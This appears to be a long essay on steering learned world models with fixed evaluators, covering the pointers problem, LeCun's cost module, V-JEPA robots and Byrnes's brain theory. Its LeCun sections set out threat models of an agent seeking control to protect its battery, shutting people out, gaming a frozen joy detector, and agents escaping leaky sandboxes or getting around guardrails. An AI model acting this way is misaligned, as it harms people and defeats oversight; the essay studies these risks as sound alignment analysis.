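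Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. They rank another world low because its pictures include mass graves on the news. The AI could conclude that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. Having people rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could foresee all the consequences.

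An AI also has to choose which model of the world to plan with. If it uses a person's model, its predictions will be only as good as that person's. If it uses its own, that model may not define the things the person values.

Wentworth hopes that many human concepts do have counterparts. Trees grow all over the Earth, and you can learn about the others by examining one, so even an alien that thinks very differently would probably find the concept useful. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, formalizes this idea mathematically. It considers two agents that, like the two sugar robots, make the same predictions using different latent variables, and examines when one agent can be sure that its variable has a translation in the other's model.

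The guarantee requires, roughly, that knowing the variable makes separate pieces of evidence independent of each other, and that each piece is enough to reveal the variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these two conditions are both necessary and sufficient. A coin's bias nearly meets both. Once someone knows the bias, one long run of tosses doesn't help predict another, and either run is enough to estimate the bias. Even when the conditions hold, the agents still have to work out which word goes with which variable. Human flourishing seems unlikely to meet the second condition, since learning that one family is doing well reveals little about how the rest of humanity is doing.

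### Attaching the score to a concept inside the agent

If an agent has already learned roughly the right concept, people could look for that concept inside the agent and base the score on it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "just retarget the search". Researchers would use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network's activations represent, to find a concept such as "what the user intends". They would also find the network's process for searching for plans and rewire it to search for plans that satisfy this concept. The scoring rule could then be a single line of code, because the variable it reads would already represent the concept.

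The proposal assumes that the network contains such a concept and a general search process that people can redirect. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to build the target from several of the network's concepts and repeat the rewiring regularly during training. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

Commenters on the proposal doubted that trained networks would contain a search that anyone could redirect so easily. A network can't compare 10^100 plans but might compare ten, or a million, so most of its competence would lie in which plans it came up with, and training would have tuned that to the original goal. One commenter argued that if someone wanted Stockfish to collect as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its knowledge of winning positions would be useless and they would have to recompute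 its endgame tables. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts serve many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful guide to any destination. The objection is weaker for an agent whose programmers built the planner as a separate part, since they would know where to connect a new score, but any habits the agent had learned for its old goal would still interfere.

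Byrnes calls his version for agents of that kind a plan for "mediocre alignment". The agent first learns about the world, including what people mean by "human flourishing". Developers then record which of its activations go with that phrase, perhaps while it watches videos of people saying it, and edit its value function so that thoughts containing the concept score very highly. Byrnes compares the result to a person obsessed with the moon, who would want to visit it and would fight anyone who planned to blow it up. That person would also refuse to be tricked into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that plan while they still cared about the real one. A score attached to a concept might therefore be harder to game than one attached to a camera.

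The activations might stand for "a person saying the words *human flourishing*", and a probe trained on the same videos could make the same mistake. Developers could catch this by checking when else the activations appear. An agent that keeps learning after the edit is harder to deal with, because the activations can come to stand for something else, as in the re-encoding argument. The concept itself may also break down when the agent thinks of options unlike anything in the videos. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes named these among his main worries about the plan, which he judged to have severe and possibly unsolvable problems.

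### Scoring a plan on two concepts at once

A score can depend on more than one concept. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketched an agent that makes paperclips but lets people stay in charge. The agent rates how well each plan matches the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

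Suppose seizing the world's steel mills rates 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for control, while buying more wire rates 0.5 and 0.9. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent buys wire. If the designer counts paperclips three times as heavily, the averages become 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent seizes the mills. As with the crash penalties for cars, the weights determine how much harm the agent will accept in exchange for progress.

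The wording of the second concept matters too. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that an agent could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by taking power now and handing it back much later. "Remain in control" also covers the time in between, so an evaluator given only the final state can't check it.

In *consequentialism and corrigibility*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that if the idea is coherent, its supporters should be able to define "the human remains in control" mathematically for a toy environment. That seems a fair request, even though Byrnes's design uses a learned concept so that nobody has to write the definition. In a toy environment with a known definition, researchers could at least check whether a planner that scores well on the learned concept really leaves the human in control.

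### Do different models learn the same concepts?

All these proposals would be much safer if capable models tended to arrive at the same concepts. Researchers who had found "human flourishing" in one model could then expect to find it in the next, or in the same model after an update. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes models as surprisingly similar even when they differ in design, data and purpose, but finds no consensus on what they are converging towards.

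Some of the apparent convergence was a side effect of how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared image models with language models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 captioned images. Wider models score as more similar by chance. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

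The correction greatly weakened the trend on measures that compare the overall geometry of two models. On one of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 on a measure that counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. As models become more capable, they increasingly place the same items near each other, though not at the same distances.

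You, Jang and colleagues (2026) showed in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total link length, then checked which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the same kind of correction. When the researchers also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement dropped, and with strict matching the trend flattened out.

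A plan's position along some axis inside one model is unlikely to mean the same thing in another model. A score is more likely to carry over if it measures whether a plan lies closer to labelled examples of good outcomes than to labelled examples of bad ones. It would be least reliable for plans that are far from every example, and a creative planner will produce many of those.

Language models' activations are much less similar to one another once the models start working towards an answer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models and compared their activations using CKA, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The high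 figure is weak evidence of shared learning, because CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and models with random weights scored 0.864 while trained ones scored 0.612. The drop is more informative, because a model's width is normally the same before and after the split.

Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be right, and then applied it to other models. It was correct 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common result. When they deleted the information that the classifier relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the test. An evaluator could therefore be reading a variable that tracks the intended concept in several models but has almost no effect on their answers.

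The tools for finding concepts are another source of disagreement. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's activations down into a long list of features, many of which people can recognise. *SharedSAE* (September 2026) is encouraging because it uses one feature dictionary across language models. But earlier research found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. If one run produces a clear feature for honesty and the next doesn't, it is hard to know whether the concept comes from the model or the tool.

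Even perfect agreement between models would leave part of the pointers problem unsolved. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that models represent the same thing in the world, and suggests looking at how they use their representations in tasks. Two models trained only on photographs might both group diamonds with good glass copies. They would agree on every neighbour, but a score attached to their shared concept would reward an agent for making glass copies. A task that involved scratching the stones could expose the mistake, because glass scratches much more easily than diamond.

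## Yann LeCun's fixed cost module

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote the most explicit engineering plan for steering a learned world model with fixed code. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), written while he was at Meta, proposes an agent that learns how the world works mostly by watching it. People would write the agent's basic drives in advance, and nothing it learned could change them.

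### The parts of the agent

The agent has six modules. Three are a world model, a planner that LeCun calls the actor, and an evaluator he calls the cost module. The cost module gives each state a number that measures the agent's "discomfort", so lower is better. Of the remaining three, perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

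The planning loop is much like the one Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe. The cost module scores every state the world model predicts, and the actor revises its sequence of actions to lower the total cost.

LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so the agent can calculate how a slight change to any action would raise or lower the total cost. It can then adjust its actions directly instead of trying many at random. In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent has to act to find out what an action is worth.

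Planning is slow, so the agent also trains a quick policy to imitate its own best plans. When it acts on this policy, it doesn't use the world model or the cost module. The fixed score helped shape the policy, but it can't stop the agent from following the policy when doing so causes harm.

### Drives that never change

The cost of a state s has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

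IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a hand-written evaluator with a term for each drive. TC is the trainable critic, a value function that predicts what the intrinsic cost will be later. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time afterwards, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that cost. If a robot's battery ran flat ten minutes after the robot left its charger, the critic can learn to predict a high intrinsic cost for leaving the charger, even if the world model predicts only one minute ahead. So the intrinsic cost affects plans both by scoring predicted states and by training the critic.

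LeCun suggests many terms but gives no code for them.

| Drive | The cost is low when | What the code could read |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Forces, heat and voltages are safe | Sensors |
| Hunger | The battery is full | A battery gauge |
| Curiosity | The situation is new | The world model's prediction error |
| Company | People are nearby | Latent variables |
| Empathy | People nearby feel joy and no pain | Latent variables |

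He also mentions low costs for standing up, receiving praise and having a visible effect on the world, and a high cost for wielding dangerous tools. The battery term is easy to write. During planning it would have to read the predicted charge, but a designer could reserve a labelled output of the world model for this. No gauge measures joy, so the joy term runs into the pointers problem.

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must not be trainable or open to outside changes, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". For example, an agent that could retrain its hunger term could get rid of its hunger without charging its battery.

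But the configurator can change the weights *u*. If it set the weight on human pain to zero, that term would remain in the cost but have no effect. LeCun suggests allowing only simple reweighting of the intrinsic cost, because anything more complex might make the drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, notes that people could also change the agent's motivations only through the configurator. A designer could lock the weights on the guardrails, but would then have to get them right the first time, and the designers of self-driving cars failed to do that with crash penalties. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

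### Planning towards a photograph

Researchers at Meta, including LeCun, have built part of this design. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on video and used it to control robot arms. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an encoding of what comes next rather than the picture itself, so it can ignore details such as the position of each blade of grass.

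The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their encodings. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how a robot's movements would change the encoding. They trained this second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

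To set a task, the researchers give the robot a photograph of the finished result. The planner minimises this cost:

E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the encoding of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and z_g is the encoding of the photograph. P is the encoding the world model predicts after the actions a₁ to a_T. Each encoding is a list of about 360,000 numbers. The evaluator subtracts one list from the other and adds up the sizes of the differences. For example, if the lists had three numbers, a prediction of (2, 5, 1) and a goal of (2, 3, 2) would give a cost of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

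The planner uses random sampling instead of the gradients LeCun recommends. It samples 800 action sequences, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a rival world model that generates video.

This cost avoids the re-encoding problem that would defeat a score written for particular latent variables. The photograph and the camera image go through the same encoder, so if two variables swap positions, they swap in both lists and the distance stays the same. Nobody has to know what the numbers mean. Other changes to the encoding could still change which near misses count as close.

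Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that do not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
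| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

People did some of the planning in the last two tasks by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. LeCun's proposal gives this planning job to the configurator. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. Longer plans are harder, since prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

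The system has no drives, critic or configurator. It shows that a fixed rule can steer a learned world model without anyone labelling the model's variables, as long as someone can photograph the goal. No photograph could specify human welfare. A picture of smiling people could leave out something terrible, just as Wentworth's pictures of possible worlds left out a genocide.

### Better predictions with the same score

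Meta's researchers have since improved the robots without changing the evaluator. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The cost is still the distance to an encoded photograph, but the robot now gets only one photograph, which shows the final state. With the largest model, a real arm succeeded in 67% of trials at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing. With the next largest, which has 4 billion parameters, the rates were 60%, 30% and 21%.

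Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. In a simulated kitchen with an appliance between the arm and its goal, arms controlled by the smallest models got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Larger models, trained to predict further ahead, got past it. Going around an obstacle can mean moving away from the goal first, so a distance score is a poor guide unless the world model can accurately predict the end of the detour. Chess programs have the same difficulty when they count material partway through an exchange of pieces.

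Other researchers have changed what the distance measures. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of planning by distance promising but limited. According to the summary in *VJEPA* (2026), it shapes the encoding so that distances approximate a value function. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a simulated arm succeeded 35.2% of the time with a recent version of Meta's model and 58.3% with a better predictor and the same cost function. The full system, which represents a scene as separate objects, reached 86.1%. The rule in these systems is still a one-line formula, but training increasingly determines which outcomes count as close to the goal, so people have written less of the evaluation by hand than the formula suggests.

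Getting the photograph can also take some work. Zholus and colleagues had the robot run a preset motion and placed the object by hand. A test of success may also cover less than the photograph shows. In one task from *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), a cup stands in front of a closed drawer. A robot that knocked the cup over would still pass, because success depends only on whether the drawer ends up open far enough.

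### Why hunger could make an agent seek control

None of these robots has the drives that LeCun proposed. The most detailed argument about what such drives would do comes from Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful. An agent can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, and Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Having resources and keeping others from changing its goals also help.

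He applies this to three of LeCun's drives. An agent with a hunger term might worry that people won't recharge it, so it could benefit from charming them or, better still, from arranging to recharge without asking. If it has a pain term, people might cause it pain or fail to protect it from other sources of pain. A curious agent may expect people to run out of interesting things for it to do. In each case, the agent lowers its expected cost by gaining more control over its situation.

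Suppose a robot's code adds 1 point of cost for every hour its battery is empty and 0.1 points for moving furniture. The world model predicts a 10% chance that someone will unplug the charger overnight and leave the robot without power for eight hours, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8 points. Pushing a cabinet against the door has a cost of 0.1, so the robot shuts people out, although its code contains nothing about people or doors. If the designer adds a 5-point penalty for blocking doors, the robot might hide the charger in a cupboard instead.

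One suggestion is to delete the three drives, but Byrnes replies that curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all, and that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. Another suggestion is to treat the agent well, since people also feel hunger and pain and can still be good colleagues. But people have other motives, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. Byrnes points out that sociopaths also get hungry, and that treating them well does not make them kind.

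Byrnes's argument establishes that an agent has an incentive, but how the agent acts on it depends on its other drives and how far ahead it plans. In the timed tests of V-JEPA 2, the robot arm planned one movement at a time, and each movement was at most about 13 centimetres. A robot that plans only that far ahead can't work out that locking a door would benefit it, so the good behaviour of today's robots is not evidence against Byrnes's argument.

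### A frozen detector of human joy

LeCun's social drives are supposed to make the robot kind. Because the paper describes them in only a few phrases, Byrnes had to guess how someone would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Developers combine the ratings into a weighted average, in which pain lowers the score, and train a network to predict it. They then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

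Byrnes imagines the agent strapping people into beds and giving them an endless supply of heroin, until they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip on. The frozen network might give this scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and detect no pain. He admits that the agent would not necessarily seek this out, just as he doesn't seek out heroin although he would presumably enjoy it. But he thinks some failure of this kind is fairly likely.

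The agent might not need real people to get a high score. If films of happy people also score well, it could make its own films and find that certain odd textures score higher than any real person does. The network learned from ordinary scenes, so nobody can be sure how it will score such a film.

The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from intrinsic costs the agent has experienced, but has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has done, perhaps involving technology the agent has just invented. Even with a perfect detector of joy, the critic could wrongly predict that some strange plan will lead to joy. Search makes both problems worse, as it does with the errors in a chess formula.

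One remedy would be a penalty for unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. He also notes that if developers could read the trained critic well enough, they might correct the agent's motivations in the critic itself, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

A commenter suggested building the detector on a model already trained on huge amounts of video, with a simple classifier to identify human feelings from its encodings. Byrnes replied that he had assumed developers would do this anyway. Such training would probably help the detector recognise joy in unfamiliar settings. But it would not teach the detector to exclude joy from a heroin drip, because the people on the drip may really feel it.

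### Fixed code and changing variables

Another commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the world model's latent variables as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the joy detector more reliable in new situations, but thought it would make labelling harder. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label might depend on which of these the agent is thinking about, and people can't tell that from the video.

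The variables also change as the world model learns, while the module that reads them stays fixed. Byrnes wrote that he was "confused about how this is supposed to work". *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes a related drawback of JEPA models: software that doesn't learn can't interpret their predictions. A hand-written intrinsic cost is such software. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA avoid the difficulty because their encoders are frozen and their evaluators only compare two encodings. An agent that kept improving its concepts couldn't keep its encoder frozen, and a term for joy couldn't rely on comparing encodings unless someone supplied an example of the right kind of joy.

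One reply is that the whole system could change slowly. A commenter treated immutability as a matter of degree and described a fixed module as one that people revise very slowly and carefully between versions. Developers could also slow the world model's learning, so that the critic, the tools for reading the model and people's understanding of the agent could keep up. Separate networks would translate the agent's predicted states into text for people to check. The commenter later proposed training the agent on the outputs of a language model that acts as a good example, and argued in a separate post that a modified version of LeCun's agent might be alignable.

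This could work technically, since a detector that developers retrain for each version doesn't have to survive years of change. But it gives up much of what makes the agent attractive. The commenter thought the highest-level concepts might have to stay nearly the same for at least five years for the public to adjust, and a company whose competitor updated its model every few months would be under pressure not to wait. The translators are also learned networks, which can make mistakes.

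### Guardrails as ordinary engineering

LeCun's answer to safety worries is to add guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs, along with damage to the agent. In a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) presented the same modules as "Objective-Driven AI".

Other cost terms can outweigh a guardrail that is only a cost term. The robot with the 5-point penalty for blocking doors would still block one if it expected to spend a 48-hour weekend without power. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* suggests a stricter guardrail that rejects any plan whose predicted states include a catastrophe, however well the plan scores otherwise. This is possible because the agent explicitly predicts the results of its plans before acting. According to the post, safety work on such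 agents will probably resemble the work on self-driving cars, with extensive testing and backup systems, but a powerful enough agent could learn to get around the checks.

Such a check can only reject catastrophes that it can recognise. Code can easily reject plans in which a robot arm would move too fast if the arm's position is predicted without latent variables. RoboJEPA, for example, predicts it by adding up the arm's movements. A check for plans that deceive people would have to find deception among the latent variables. Ordinary engineering therefore seems well suited to preventing physical harm by robots, but much less suited to stopping an agent from manipulating its owners.

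LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone directing them to, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In Seoul that October, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

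A good sandbox has one large advantage over a cost term, since it limits what an agent can do whatever its motives are. But knowing that escapes are preventable in principle is not much comfort if one of the leading AI companies built a leaky sandbox. LeCun's approach also relies on early failures being small enough to learn from. Byrnes thinks researchers shouldn't leave the intrinsic cost until later, because they might finish and publish the rest of the design first. He compares this to engineering a new intelligent species before working out how to make it care about people. He thinks the problem is probably solvable, since human brains have similar drives and people are sometimes kind.

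## How a fixed evaluator trains predictors: the brain

LeCun's proposal leaves open how a fixed module could read a world model whose variables keep changing. The same problem arises in animal brains. A rat's appetite for salt is innate, but the grown rat has to apply it to things its genes could not have specified, such as a metal lever in a laboratory. In Byrnes's theory, small predictors learn to translate the rat's knowledge into a few simple signals, and the innate circuits score only those signals.

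### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part has to learn its function. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that the genes specify. In a planning agent's terms, the cortex holds the world model and most of the planner, and the steering subsystem is the evaluator. Its rules come from evolution rather than a programmer, but they change little with the animal's experience.

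Byrnes compares these rules to tax software that attaches a certain form whenever a company is in Texas. One rule raises goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding eating and reducing fertility. No such rule could refer to debt or soy sauce, because people learn those concepts from scratch and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store them. A designer who wants to reward sugar on the shelf has the same problem if they don't know which latent variable counts it.

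The steering subsystem therefore has its own crude senses. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird is diving, and a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes makes the mouse run. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise birds much better, but genes can't connect an escape reflex to neurons whose meaning depends on what the mouse sees during its life.

### What a learned predictor does

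A learned predictor forecasts one signal in the steering subsystem a fraction of a second ahead. The signal might be for a salty taste, goosebumps or crying. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors. A predictor's input is activity from across the cortex, including the latent variables of whatever thought the animal is having. When the real signal arrives, the difference between it and the forecast corrects the predictor.

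Byrnes doesn't commit to an equation, but the simplest rule of this kind multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results to get a forecast p. Once the real signal y is known, every weight changes:

w ← w + η(y − p)x

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose one latent variable in a rat's cortex is 1 whenever a certain lever is out and 0 otherwise. Salty water always follows the lever, so y is 1. If η is 0.5 and the variable's weight starts at 0, the forecasts on successive trials are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The weights of inputs that stay at 0 don't change.

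Nobody has to know in advance which variable represents the lever. A different variable may represent it in a second rat, and that rat's predictor will put the weight there instead. If the cortex later re-encodes the lever, the forecasts will be wrong until a few more tastes correct them, whereas a frozen detector like the one in Byrnes's version of LeCun's agent would stay wrong. But a predictor can only learn to forecast a signal that the fixed circuits already produce, and they don't produce one for human flourishing.

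Together, the forecasts turn any thought into a short list of numbers in a fixed format, such as 0.9 for salt, 0 for sweetness and 0.1 for pain. An innate rule can combine these numbers with the state of the body, even though nothing in the rule represents levers.

People can try something like this on themselves. Byrnes points out in the comments on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) that he can't salivate just by deciding to. Vividly imagining a salty cracker makes him salivate a little, and fetching one works better. Each time he imagines a cracker and no salt follows, the error trains the predictor to respond slightly less to imagined crackers.

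### When the fixed circuit defers to a forecast

One predictor forecasts the overall score of a thought, which Byrnes calls valence, so it is the brain's value function. If the actual score is positive, the thought persists and can control the muscles, but if it is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another. Someone choosing between going to the gym and going to a café compares them by thinking of one and then the other.

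If the steering subsystem has no better information, it defers to the value function, and the forecast becomes the actual score. If its own senses or the other predictors supply better information, it overrides the forecast with its own score. Suppose a child reaches for a hot stove and the value function forecasts +0.3. The child feels pain, the steering subsystem's fixed circuit sets the score to −1, and the difference of −1.3 corrects the value function.

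Deferring also lets the value function learn to forecast bad scores earlier. After the first burn, it forecasts a bad score for the moment just before contact. The next time the child's hand gets that close, the circuit defers, so the bad forecast becomes the actual score and trains the value function to forecast a bad score for the moment before that. With enough repetitions, the value function would forecast a bad score even for walking towards the stove with a hand out. This is close to temporal difference learning, a standard way of training value functions in AI.

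### From a first taste to a plan for cake

Byrnes's main worked example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, that he once ate. He already had a concept of eating this cake, and as he raised the fork, his predictors forecast a mildly pleasant reaction. The taste signals went to both his cortex and his medulla, part of the brainstem. From the medulla they reached innate circuits, which responded to the taste, the texture and the state of his body with salivation, hormones and a high score. This reaction was much stronger than forecast, and the errors corrected the predictors. From then on, they forecast a strong reaction whenever the concept of eating prinsesstårta was active in his cortex.

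That explains why he wanted a second bite, but ordering a cake for next week takes planning. Byrnes imagines a ladder of thoughts that runs from idly musing about the cake, through a possible plan and a firm decision, to lifting a forkful to the mouth. Since early childhood, his value function has had the chance to learn that musing about something sometimes leads to a plan, and that a plan often leads to the thing itself, so it forecasts a higher score at each step. Suppose musing gets 0.1, a rough plan 0.3 and phoning the bakery 0.6. When he thinks of phoning, the score goes up and the idea persists. If his mind drifts back to musing, the score drops and that thought is easier to displace, so he ends up making the call.

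One reader objected that vividly imagining the cake should activate the concept of cake more strongly than looking up a cash machine in order to buy eggs, even though the errand is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell fantasies from workable plans, so something in the cortex must distinguish them, and that the value function learns to use that signal. This is plausible, but he doesn't say what the signal is, and he admits he has no rigorous model of this step.

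The other predictors can also affect the plan. One of them forecasts eating, and if Byrnes feels sick when he picks up the phone, an innate rule lowers the score of any thought that seems to lead to food. Ordering the cake then feels unpleasant, although he knows he will be well by next week. He may still order it if the value function's forecast is high enough to outweigh the nausea.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

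Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the rat then received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect.

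After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. One night the researchers injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic severe salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never been in. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. This change in behaviour was statistically clear despite the small number of rats (p = 0.001). They pushed the lever down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, and over 80% of them also made the licking movements that rats make when something tastes good. They approached the sugar lever about as much as before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't simply made them more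 excitable.

The researchers gave the rats the salt solution again only after these trials. Signs of enjoyment were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Some days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

A value function that had learned only from the rats' past would have scored the lever badly, because every squirt of salt had been unpleasant. On Byrnes's account, the rats had a separate forecast of the salty taste, and an innate rule scored that forecast according to the body's needs. For example, the rule might multiply the forecast by −1 when the rat has enough sodium and by +1 when it has too little.

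| | Enough sodium | Short of sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of salty taste | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value function's forecast | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Innate rule's score | −0.9 | +0.9 |

The score the rat acts on has changed, even though neither forecast has. An agent that stored only the total score of each past experience would have to taste the salt again to learn that it was now good. With separate forecasts of salt, sweetness and pain, a fixed rule can take a new need into account at once, even for objects that the rule can't represent.

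Nothing the rats did could bring the salt, so the experiment is weaker evidence about plans. Byrnes now suggests that the sudden high score strengthened whatever the rat was thinking about, which was probably the lever because it had just appeared.

### A reach of a few seconds

Other rats failed a very similar test. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes compares the salt result with work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever.

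Byrnes thinks a delay of a few seconds probably explains the difference. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of tastes and other bodily reactions extend only a few seconds ahead, while the value function's forecast extends much further.

The rats' behavior at the flaps partly supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it eagerly when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to the food. They seem to have acted on an outdated value function when they were far from the food, and their lack of hunger affected their behavior only when they were close to eating. When Balleine and Dickinson later varied the distance, fresh experience of the food again mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate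 ones.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague supports the same conclusion. In Byrnes's simplified telling, pressing a lever opened a door to salty water for one group of rats and a door to plain water for the other. Each group's other door opened by itself from time to time. When the researchers later deprived all the rats of salt, the two groups pressed the lever equally often. Needing salt made the rats press more, but it didn't direct them to the action that had produced salt. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage itself triggered a weak forecast of salt, which made any action that came to mind more attractive.

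In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, since people can feel nauseous just from thinking about a food that once made them sick. But if he is broadly right about rats, their innate rules can directly score only the next few seconds of a plan, and the value function has to score the rest.

### Other explanations of the salt experiment

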